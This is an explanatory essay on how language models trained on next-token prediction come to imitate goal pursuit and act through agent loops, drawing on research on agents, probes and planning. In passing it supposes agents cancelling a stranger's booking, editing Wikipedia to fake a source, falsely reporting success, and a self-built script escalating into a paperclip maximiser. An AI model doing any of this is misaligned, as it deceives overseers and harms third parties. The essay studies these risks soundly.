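# How a language model that imitates text could come to imitate goal-directed behaviour and take actions

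## What is the claim, and what needs explaining?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing (books, web pages, computer code, records of conversations) by having it predict the next small piece of a document from everything that came before. During training, the model does not act in any environment, and its score does not depend on completing tasks. Yet software built on such models now searches the web, edits files, runs programs and carries out tasks that take many steps. The claim is that the training explains much of this behaviour, because a system that has learned to imitate text can come to imitate the pursuit of goals, and its output can become action.

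### Predicting the next token

Before a model sees any text, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A document is then a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the document gives the probability of the whole document. So a model that predicts one token at a time also assigns probabilities to entire stories, arguments and plans.

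The usual training score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. Take a text that begins "She had to be in Oxford by noon, so she went to the", and suppose that in writing of this kind the next word is "station" three times in four and "airport" one time in four. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has a loss of 0.42 bits when the word is "station" and 2 bits when it is "airport", an average of 0.81. A model that gives each word 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "station" 99% and "airport" 1% has almost no loss when the word is "station" but 6.6 bits when it is "airport", an average of 1.67. No other split does better than 3/4 and 1/4, because average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies.

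The score doesn't depend on whether going to the station was the better way to reach Oxford. If most people in the training text choose badly, predicting the bad choice scores best. But the missing word names something a person chose in order to reach a goal, and predicting such words well across millions of documents requires some grasp of what people do when they need to be somewhere.

The 0.81 bits that remain even for the best model are the example's entropy, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, argues that larger models will keep reducing the loss, possibly as far as the entropy of text itself, and that a better language model must have a better world model, an internal account of what follows from what. A user can query that world model by describing some events and asking what happens next. According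 to the essay, though, the answer approximates what an average person would expect to happen. That expectation can differ from a forecast of the event itself.

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. In the Oxford example, it would draw "station" about three times in four. Training and generation use the same function, but in training the preceding tokens come from a document, while in generation a growing share of them are tokens the program drew earlier.

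A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. They typically first train it, still by next-token prediction, on sample conversations that contain the kind of reply they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a reward. Nearly all agents in everyday use have been through post-training, so their behaviour is poor evidence about what prediction alone produces.

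### What counts as pursuing a goal

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss, but the finished model need not have a goal of lowering the loss or predicting well. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain through selection for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay also describes work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating those curves, a mechanism that could not be guessed from the phrase "next-token prediction".

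The essay's argument against dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors works. A training objective does not determine the mechanism a model uses to earn the reward, so the objective can neither rule out goals inside the model nor establish that there are any.

A definition based on behaviour avoids some of this difficulty. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and Fox, 2024) starts from a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. A decision is goal-directed with respect to that function to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision is optimising the function" predicts it well. To measure this, they work out what behaviour the hypothesis implies and compare it with the observed behaviour. Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees, is always relative to a stated goal, and can be measured without inspecting the system's insides.

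Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, often mean something stronger, which they call "consequentialist". Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition* defines this as selecting actions on the basis of their predicted consequences. The system does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y. This sense of the word is unrelated to the ethical theory that judges acts by their results. Such a system must predict what follows from each option, rank the possible outcomes, and output the option whose predicted outcome ranks highest. When predictions are uncertain, a ranking is not enough. The system then needs numerical values for outcomes, so that it can weigh a small chance of an excellent result against a good chance of a fair one.

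Much existing software meets this definition within narrow bounds. A chess engine that searches many moves ahead picks each move for its expected effect on the game, but it considers only legal moves and predicts only what will happen on the board. People's plans can extend across many domains. In Yudkowsky's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives the car to the supermarket for milk. Most of the worry about consequentialist AI is about systems that could similarly use anything in the world as a means to their goals.

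Behaviour can also look consequentialist without any forecasting, which Yudkowsky calls "pseudoconsequentialist". Natural selection produced spiders whose webs catch prey, though it has no model of webs or prey. A program that learned the video game Pong by trial and error may only repeat the paddle movements that won before. While circumstances stay the same, an observer has trouble telling such a system from one that forecasts. The difference shows when circumstances change. For example, natural selection did not promptly adjust when people began to use birth control.

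Imitation is hard to place in these categories. Yudkowsky lists imitation-based agents, which are built to copy a reference human as exactly as possible, among the proposals for avoiding consequentialism, because such a system would choose actions that resemble the human's rather than choosing them for their effects. But the human does choose actions for their effects, so a close enough copy will do what somebody pursuing a goal would have done. It will score as goal-directed on MacDermott and Fox's measure whether or not it forecasts anything internally. Yudkowsky doubts for a related reason that consequentialism is easy to remove. Linking actions to consequences is close to what makes an advanced AI useful, so a useful imitator may have to solve the same problems as a consequentialist.

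### Five routes from prediction to goals

In July 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why a language model would ever start trying to achieve things in the world, when it could simply go on outputting predicted text. The user accepted that nothing in principle limits such a model's abilities to the human level. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with five ways in which goal-directed behaviour could arise. He first wrote "consequentialist" and later changed it to "goal-directed", remarking that each term has some baggage. The task of getting a traveller to Oxford by noon can illustrate all five ways.

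1. **Imitating an agent.** The model produces what a competent travel agent would write next, up to and including the booking.
2. **Predicting which action came before an outcome.** Somebody gives the model a text stating that the traveller was in Oxford at noon because at eight o'clock she had done something, lets the model fill in the something, and then does it. This is outcome conditioning.
3. **Goal-directed thinking in the service of prediction.** Any predictor faces internal trade-offs, such as what to spend computation on and what to keep in memory. A strong one may settle some of them by forecasting how each option would affect its predictions, and that way of working may carry over to other matters unpredictably.
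4. **Reinforcement learning.** Developers reward the model when the traveller arrives on time. The training may strengthen one of the behaviours already described, for instance by pushing the model to imitate the sort of agent who would earn a high reward, or it may create goal pursuit from scratch.
5. **An outer loop.** A separate program lists the available trains, has the model forecast what would follow from taking each, and selects the one with the best forecast. The model only predicts, and the program does the choosing.

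Christiano thought in 2022 that imitation was probably the most common of the five in practice, and that it posed little danger if the person imitated had acceptable aims. He expected developers to use outcome conditioning, reinforcement learning and outer loops as well, because these would get more done than imitation alone, especially once models passed human ability. He thought all three bring the familiar risks of systems that optimise for results. Goal-directed thinking that arises as a by-product of prediction was the most speculative of the five, and he had seen no concerning examples of it. It would also be the most worrying if it happened, since a model with some other goal might keep predicting well because doing so served that goal, and so pass the tests meant to catch it. He warned that the list was incomplete and that real systems would probably mix several of these processes.

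Of the items on the list, the asker found the outer loop easy to understand. Outcome conditioning seemed to the asker like a way to build an oracle, which answers questions for a person or company that then acts. The asker could not see how the oracle would itself become an actor without an outer loop. The asker objected most strongly to the claim that a language model may imitate the behaviour of an agent, because it assumes a jump from imitating what people say to imitating what they do, and that jump was what the asker wanted explained. Some months later, another reader came back to the thread to press for an answer on this point.

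The objection covers two separate gaps. The first is between text and effects. A sentence about booking a train doesn't book one until a person or program carries it out. An agent loop, which is a program that runs the model's output as commands and returns the results to its input, closes this gap with ordinary software. The second gap is in what the model has learned. Text is a partial record of human conduct that contains a lot of talk but little of the unspoken skill of getting things done. This leaves open whether a model that has learned to imitate the text has also learned to imitate the conduct, and connecting it to a booking system doesn't answer that question. Christiano's list assumes a sufficient answer, which is reasonable in a brief reply but doesn't resolve the asker's complaint.

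### What a working agent leaves open

In 2026 the asker returned to the thread to say that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how language models can serve as agents. The remark is plainly right about whether this can happen. The asker had foreseen this sort of resolution in 2022, noting that examples of language models trained to act in pursuit of goals would show that it was possible without providing the argument the asker had requested.

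That is roughly what happened. A present-day agent has typically been trained by next-token prediction on a vast body of text, supervised learning on sample conversations, and reinforcement learning, and it runs inside an agent loop. When it books the right train, several of Christiano's routes could explain the success equally well. It may be reproducing the habits of the travel agents in its training text. Reinforcement may have strengthened whatever sequences of commands tended to end in a confirmed ticket. It may also be comparing forecasts of different journeys. Observing the base model alone would rule out only some of these explanations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) starts with a model fresh from pre-training that can write code as well as a person when prompted or fine-tuned in the right way, and points out that people still do not know how the model produces that capability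 internally.

The route matters because each one leads us to expect different behaviour in untested situations. Suppose the line to Oxford closes for a week. A system that repeats habits may go on booking the usual train, like the Pong player whose game has changed, while a system that forecasts arrivals will look for a coach. If the forecasting system can also use a computer freely, it may find methods that no travel agent would have considered, some of them unwelcome, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation to free a seat. A system that faithfully imitates decent travel agents would seldom do that, but it would also seldom find a brilliant solution that they had all missed.

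The remedy also depends on where an agent's aims come from. If they come from the people it imitates, developers can change them by changing the training text or specifying a different character in the prompt. If they come from reinforcement, developers would need to examine the reward, especially any gap between what it measures and what they wanted. With an outer loop, the goal is written in a few lines of ordinary code that anyone can read and edit, though the forecasts behind each choice remain as opaque as the model that makes them.

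## How does predicted text become an action?

An agent loop turns a language model's text into actions. It sends text to the model, looks for a command in the reply, runs the command, adds the result to the text and starts again. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, meaning the code around it. The agent loop is the core of that code, which many engineers call a wrapper.

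### The loop, step by step

Suppose a developer wants an agent to repair a small program that fails its test. The file `price.py` contains a function, `total`, that should add up a list of prices. The wrapper starts with a prompt that states the task ("make the tests pass") and two rules: anything after `RUN:` goes to the computer's command line, and `DONE` ends the job. A run might go like this.

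1. The model generates `I'll see what fails. RUN: pytest`. The wrapper finds the marker, runs the testing program `pytest`, and appends what it prints: `FAILED test_total: assert 3 == 5`.
2. Given this longer text, the model generates `RUN: cat price.py`, the command that prints a file. The wrapper appends the file's contents, which include the line `for i in range(1, len(prices)):`.
3. The model generates `Python counts from 0, so this loop skips the first price. RUN: sed -i 's/range(1/range(0/' price.py`, a command that replaces the 1 with a 0. The command prints nothing, and the wrapper appends `(no output)`.
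4. The model generates `RUN: pytest`. The wrapper appends `1 passed`.
5. The model generates `DONE. The loop was skipping the first price.` The wrapper finds the word `DONE` and stops.

At every turn the model extends a document. Programmers produce documents of this kind all the time, and in them the programmer usually looks at the code right after a test fails.

The wrapper also halts the model after each command. Otherwise the model would continue the document by writing the test's output too, and that output would be a guess. The wrapper inserts the real output instead, so the model is debugging the actual code rather than writing a fictional account of debugging.

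*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an agent at step t a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent's policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. A language model already supplies such a policy, because an action is a string of tokens like any other. A developer can therefore put the model in a loop without changing anything inside it. The text it continues then includes its own earlier actions, so errors can build up over many steps.

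### Actions that are already text

In much modern work, writing the text is the action, so the jump from saying to doing that puzzled the Effective Altruism Forum user doesn't arise. An administrator deletes a file by typing a command. People also act by writing when they commit a change to a program's code, send an email accepting an offer, fill in an order or play chess by post. A model that has learned to predict such records can produce the same characters, which have the usual effect if a computer or a recipient treats them in the usual way. Training text contains plenty of these records, and also plenty of reports of actions, such as "She deleted the file", which no computer will run.

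Other actions need a text notation before a model can take them. For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built a text-only web browser. At each step the wrapper gave GPT-3 the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of progress, and the model had to answer with one of about ten commands, such as `Search`, `Quote`, `Clicked on link` or `Scrolled down`. GPT-3 could not use the browser after pre-training alone because it had never seen the format. The researchers therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a graphical version of the browser, and trained the model to predict the commands those people issued. This is imitation learning, done by next-token prediction. The researchers then used human judgements of the answers to improve on what imitation alone achieved.

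A click at least has a name in English. The twist of a robot's joint has none, but Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, showed that it doesn't need one. Their model, Gato, handles text, images, video games and a robot arm with a single network. Each button press becomes a whole number below 1,024. The strength of each joint movement falls into one of 1,024 bins, and each bin has its own token. For a sequence of tokens s₁, …, s_L, the training loss is

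L(θ) = − Σₗ mₗ log p_θ(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and mₗ is 1 if token l is text or an action and 0 if it is something the agent observed. This is the ordinary log loss with the observations left out. Training on whole terminal sessions is different in one respect: it scores the model on the computer's replies as well as the person's commands, so the model also gets practice at predicting what commands do.

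Gato reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of 604 control tasks. This is weaker evidence about imitating people than it may appear, because most of Gato's control data came from other AI systems that had learned their tasks through reinforcement learning. The researchers also kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 started from models that had already learned from web text and images. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, wrote each robot movement as eight whole numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper, and one that signals the end of the task. They trained the model on a mixture of web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the software lets the model choose only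 among valid action tokens. (WebGPT's wrapper was more lenient: it ignored invalid text but counted it towards the limit on actions.)

RT-2's physical skills stayed within the range of the robot demonstrations, but web text helped it use them for purposes that no demonstration contained, such as placing an object on a particular number. A version that wrote out its reasoning before acting picked a rock as an improvised hammer.

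### Thinking in the transcript

ReAct involved almost no new training. For the main experiments, Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM model without further training and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. In each example, a person had solved a similar task and written down their thoughts alongside their actions. The model then produced its own thoughts. The wrapper doesn't execute thoughts, so they have no direct effect outside the text, but they become part of the context and so change every later prediction.

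The thoughts made a large difference in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects. The model solved 71% of unseen games with the best of six ReAct prompts, and 45% with the best prompt built from the same examples without the thoughts. BUTLER, an imitation learner trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, solved 37%. In a simulated online shop, the model bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without them, while expert human shoppers did so about 60% of the time.

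*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation that the success came from mixing thoughts with actions. In its experiments, performance in ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms disrupted it. If that is right, the PaLM agent relied heavily on a template that a person had put in the prompt. The loop worked either way, but the criticism affects how much of the planning should be credited to the model.

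### What agents may do in late 2026

WebGPT could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues said they would be wary of giving a model more access, because one that could fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever happened to try it.

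OpenAI's Dots are consumer agents that can complete tasks on a user's computer unprompted, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The company opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. Each Dot has its own cloud computer with a browser. It signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* lists restaurant bookings, grocery orders and draft emails among its uses, and adds that American subscribers can let it pay for things. Meta's rival agent, Muse, does similar work, and the company reports millions of users in *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026).

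Most of the limits on these agents are in the software around the model. When a Dot has no assigned task, it may do background research, but only in a read-only mode that blocks it from sending messages, changing anything in an app or controlling the browser. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reports that Muse asks for permission before it sends an email or buys something, and that Amazon itself has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. In each case the model can still generate the text of a purchase, but other software, the user or the shop determines whether the purchase happens.

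### Is the wrapper the real agent?

One objection is that the wrapper may be the agent, since it runs the commands and enforces the limits, and the model may be only a component that predicts text.

We can test this by swapping the parts. If a person replaced the wrapper in the `price.py` example, typing in each command and pasting back the result, the repair would still succeed. It would fail if we kept the wrapper but used a model that had read only recipes. The wrapper contains nothing about prices, loops or tests, and would run unchanged if the task were to rename a folder of photographs, so it can't be what selects the steps. The model and the prompt select them, and the prompt contributes more when it includes worked examples close to the task. Loops that compare predicted outcomes before acting are an exception, because the wrapper makes the final choice.

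Noticing failure takes both the wrapper, which returns the real output, and the model, which must act differently in response. Yao and colleagues show a household game in which the model, working without thoughts, kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink even though its context already showed that the sink didn't contain one. Thoughts helped but did not solve the problem. In a sample of ReAct's failures on trivia questions, the researchers attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that includes getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. A programmer could add a line to the wrapper to detect exact repetition, but the wrapper would then be compensating for something the model lacked.

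Either the model or the wrapper can end a run. ReAct's model can issue a `finish` command, WebGPT's can end its browsing, and RT-2's can output the number that signals completion. These outputs are predictions like any other, and a model can report success while a test still fails. Wrappers therefore set limits too, such as WebGPT's cap of 100 browsing actions in its evaluations. Gato's block-stacking runs always lasted 20 seconds, so the model had no role in stopping them.

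The goal has to last from one step to the next, and these systems preserve it by writing it down. WebGPT began every step with a fresh context, so the wrapper had to include the question again each time. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this external storage to a notebook someone consults so reliably that some philosophers count it as part of that person's thinking. They also point out that a system can have abilities that its model lacks alone. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, adding explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

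The objection is right that a bare model does nothing in the world and that the surrounding code can add real ability. This does not make the model's contribution incidental. Under MacDermott and Fox's definition, which is based only on behaviour, the combined system pursues the goal, rather than the model alone. But most of what makes the system's behaviour fit one goal rather than another comes from the model's predictions and the text they continue.

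### When the model writes the wrapper

A developer can't be sure that a predictor is harmless just because it has no wrapper, since a wrapper is a short program and a language model can write programs. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story by the LessWrong user Veedrac, is based on this idea.

The model in the story is a text predictor with better intuition than anyone who has ever lived. It has no wants, no memory between runs, and can manage only about ten seconds of connected thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

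The owner doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed or placed many unwanted orders. Or some of the model's replies might have proposed improvements to the script, and later replies might have improved those, until the growing collection of programs became a superhuman pursuer of paperclips. Veedrac's point, summed up in the title, is that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that agents are merely the most effective tool a very good answer can include.

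The first half of the story relies on few assumptions. A system with no continuing goal can output a program that pursues one, because such a program is a possible answer to a question. The model can do this without a hidden motive if it has learned that language models exist, that scripts can call them, and that a helpful expert might suggest doing so.

The second half assumes much more, first of all that somebody will run the script. One commenter thought this was very likely, and joked about bored programmers building a tool that runs GPT-3's commands at the press of a button. Products that run a model's commands in this way now have millions of users.

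The story also assumes that the script works. Veedrac concedes that the model invented the command for calling itself, because it has no information about how its owner runs it. The published script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the shell would send the model a request for code with the idea missing. A better programmer would make neither mistake, and current models often correct such errors when they receive an error message, but they can't do so when a script runs once with no feedback. The largest assumption is that each round of calls improves on the last until the whole system far exceeds the model it is built from. The story gives little reason to expect this.

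One critic in the comments under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* said it read more like a story than an argument. The critic especially objected to separating the quality of a plan from the drive to carry it out, because anyone who carries out a real plan has to keep thinking along the way. Veedrac answered that the story already allows for this, since the model generates its actions one at a time, each based on what has happened so far. The reply is fair, but it also means that the finished agent would depend on the model at every step, as the agent that repaired `price.py` did, and that the model would have to be good at responding to setbacks as well as having ideas.

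Another commenter objected to the step where one copy of the model infers that it is part of an agent and should coordinate with the other copies. The commenter questioned whether the model was modelling a mind at all, let alone considering its own role in one. Veedrac replied that the model doesn't need to believe anything about itself. The script's prompts describe a system that is trying to get paperclips, and to continue that description well, a model has to work out at least roughly what the system would decide to do next.

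## What must a model learn to predict someone who pursues a goal?

A model faces much the same problem with ordinary writing as with the paperclip script. A shoe reviewer's regret about the purchase affects most sentences of the review, though the review may never state it. Chess players' strength affects every move they make, though the record of the game may leave it out. A model that infers such things from the start of a document will predict the rest better, so inferring them improves its training score. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does so.

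### Working out who is playing

Suppose a text could have come from several kinds of agent, and let z stand for the kind. The probability of what comes next is then

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) p(next | z, context).

The first factor is the probability of each kind of agent, given the text so far. The second is the probability that an agent of that kind would continue in a particular way. Bayes' rule updates the first factor after new text by multiplying each kind's probability by the chance that that kind of agent would have produced the new text, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

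Take a collection of chess games in which 10% of the players are strong. Strong players make a good move 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 20% of the time. For an unknown player's first move, the chance of a good one is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Now suppose the player makes three good moves in a row. A strong player does this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and a weaker one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The probability that this player is strong becomes

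(0.1 × 0.512) / (0.1 × 0.512 + 0.9 × 0.008) = 64/73 ≈ 0.88,

and the chance that the next move is good becomes 64/73 × 0.8 + 9/73 × 0.2 = 53/73, or about 0.73. If the fourth move is bad after all, the probability that the player is strong falls back to 0.64.

A model that ignores this evidence predicts less accurately. When the player is strong, a model that always gives good moves a 26% chance has an average log loss of 1.64 bits per move, compared with 0.72 for a model that gives them 80%. Training pushes a model to close that gap even though nobody has labelled the players.

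Developers can also supply z themselves. Maia-2 is a network trained to predict the chess moves that people at a given rating make, including their mistakes. It takes the players' ratings as an input, grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (2026) varies the rating while keeping the position and the network fixed, which isolates the effect of z.

The formula doesn't specify how a network computes its probabilities, and most of the difficulty is in the second factor. To predict what a strong player would do, the network must have some way to tell good moves from bad ones in the current position. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues more generally that a capable predictor can't model an author in isolation, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. The predictor also has to represent the author's world, probably in more detail close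 to the author than far away.

Predicting text gives a model practice at several parts of this task. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the same training objective can teach different relations, depending on what the context provides and what the model has left to predict. If a story says that a woman must be in Oxford by noon, the model practises choosing actions by predicting where she goes. If the story says that she has boarded the train, the model practises forecasting consequences by predicting what happens next. If the story opens with her arrival and then explains how she got there, the model has to work back from a result to an action.

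### Andreas's two claims

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models already did some of this. According to Andreas, a model predicting the next word sometimes infers an approximate, partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it. He argues that these inferred states then cause what the model generates, much as a writer's intentions cause what they write. Both claims are about the agent that the model is imitating at the moment. The persona selection model later applied this idea to AI assistants. Andreas does not say that the model as a whole has beliefs, because its training text came from people who disagree with one another.

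Andreas's clearest demonstration uses an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whose type the text never mentions. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles. The articles it generated contradicted one another, as the originals did, but 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, close to the true shares. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in its average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

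Experiments on real text give similar results for simple attitudes. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high value made the network write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints.

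Andreas's evidence that language models represent beliefs comes from work he did with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye. They edited a model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory procedure to make the beaker empty, and the model then never produced an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that the model tracks the scene and uses what it tracks, but weaker evidence that it represents beliefs, because the beaker's state is a fact of the story as well as something the experimenter believes.

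The evidence about desires, which matter most for goal pursuit, is even thinner. Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The models evidently answered differently for different supposed authors, but the researchers examined only the answers. A model could pick up the style of a prompt without representing anyone's wish to tell the truth.

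Andreas calls these findings narrow slices, and he opens with a GPT-3 sample that contradicts itself. The narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her as a child. He also notes that a language model puts each token through a fixed number of steps, whereas planning software often searches a branching tree of possibilities for as long as it needs to. Writing out intermediate reasoning allows the model more steps but uses up context.

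### The board inside the network

Board games allow stricter tests because the exact state of the board is known but never appears in the training text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. They trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, which did not indicate which squares were neighbours. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

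They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict, in this case, whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. With an untrained network of the same design, the error rate never fell below 25%.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the next experiment tested whether this information affected the network's predictions. The researchers altered the network's activity until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is stronger evidence because no game in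 the training data could have included those boards.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe to read the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a simpler, linear probe works if it labels each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This labelling suits a network that predicts moves for each side in turn.

Othello-GPT learned a model of the board, but its training games consisted of random moves, so they contained no attempts to win that it could imitate. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million games played by people on the website Lichess, predicting the record of each game one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting,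 which is rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying old games.

A linear probe read the contents of squares from this network with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then erased a piece from the network's internal representation of the board, usually one it was about to move, but left the game record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from about 41% to 92%.

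Karvonen also tested whether the network represents a player's skill, which is very close to z in the worked example. A second probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Subtracting the direction that corresponds to skill from the network's activity cut its win rate from about 70% to 12%. Adding it barely helped in normal games, but when each game began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more weak play although it is capable of better. The mixture formula implies the same prediction for a player who starts badly.

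These networks learned only by imitation, and they show that a network can learn both the position and the strength of the players from predicting game records. They don't show that it learns to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network in 2024, but that network, Leela Chess Zero, was trained to win by playing against itself. Look-ahead helps such a network win whether or not any human player uses it, so the finding isn't evidence about what imitation teaches.

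### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is one way to test whether models that learned from text look ahead. The writer of a couplet has a small goal in the second line, which is to end on a word that both rhymes and makes sense, and needs to choose the earlier words so that they lead to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, each roughly standing for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the line end in "habit", and suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself made it end in "jaguar". With "rabbit"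 suppressed, the earlier words changed too, and the hunger became "a powerful habit". When the researchers inserted features for chosen words into 25 other poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is direct evidence of planning several words ahead, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its planning might not come from prediction alone.

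Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, addressed the second problem by testing 23 open models, many of them base models. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. Without the change, one model ended a line about soaring with "true joy will sing". With it, the model wrote "bathed in a golden light", so the new rhyme also altered the words leading up to it. For most models, the substitute rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did.

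They also checked whether the words in the middle of a line prepare for the rhyme at its end. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the first line was no longer there to rhyme with. Base models generally scored lower than their post-trained versions. Training on prediction alone therefore seems to produce some preparation, and post-training seems to add to it.

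Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give reason for caution about the first of these results. In 14 models, they replaced the internal activity at one point with activity from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, doing this at the line break redirected the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the other 13, it had almost no effect, although in the largest of them a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Those models used the last word of the first line when they had to produce a rhyme. Most of the steering by Maar and colleagues worked at that last word, where it may amount to giving the model a different word to rhyme with. This criticism doesn't apply to the fill-in test, because it measures the words in between.

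*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a plan must cause both a later word and earlier words that prepare for it. The simplest test is a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" here, a model must already represent the coming word "accountant". Qwen-3 14B got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models in the family always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in failed cases made it more likely. Base models did slightly better on this task than post-trained ones, so planning one word ahead does not depend on training with reward.

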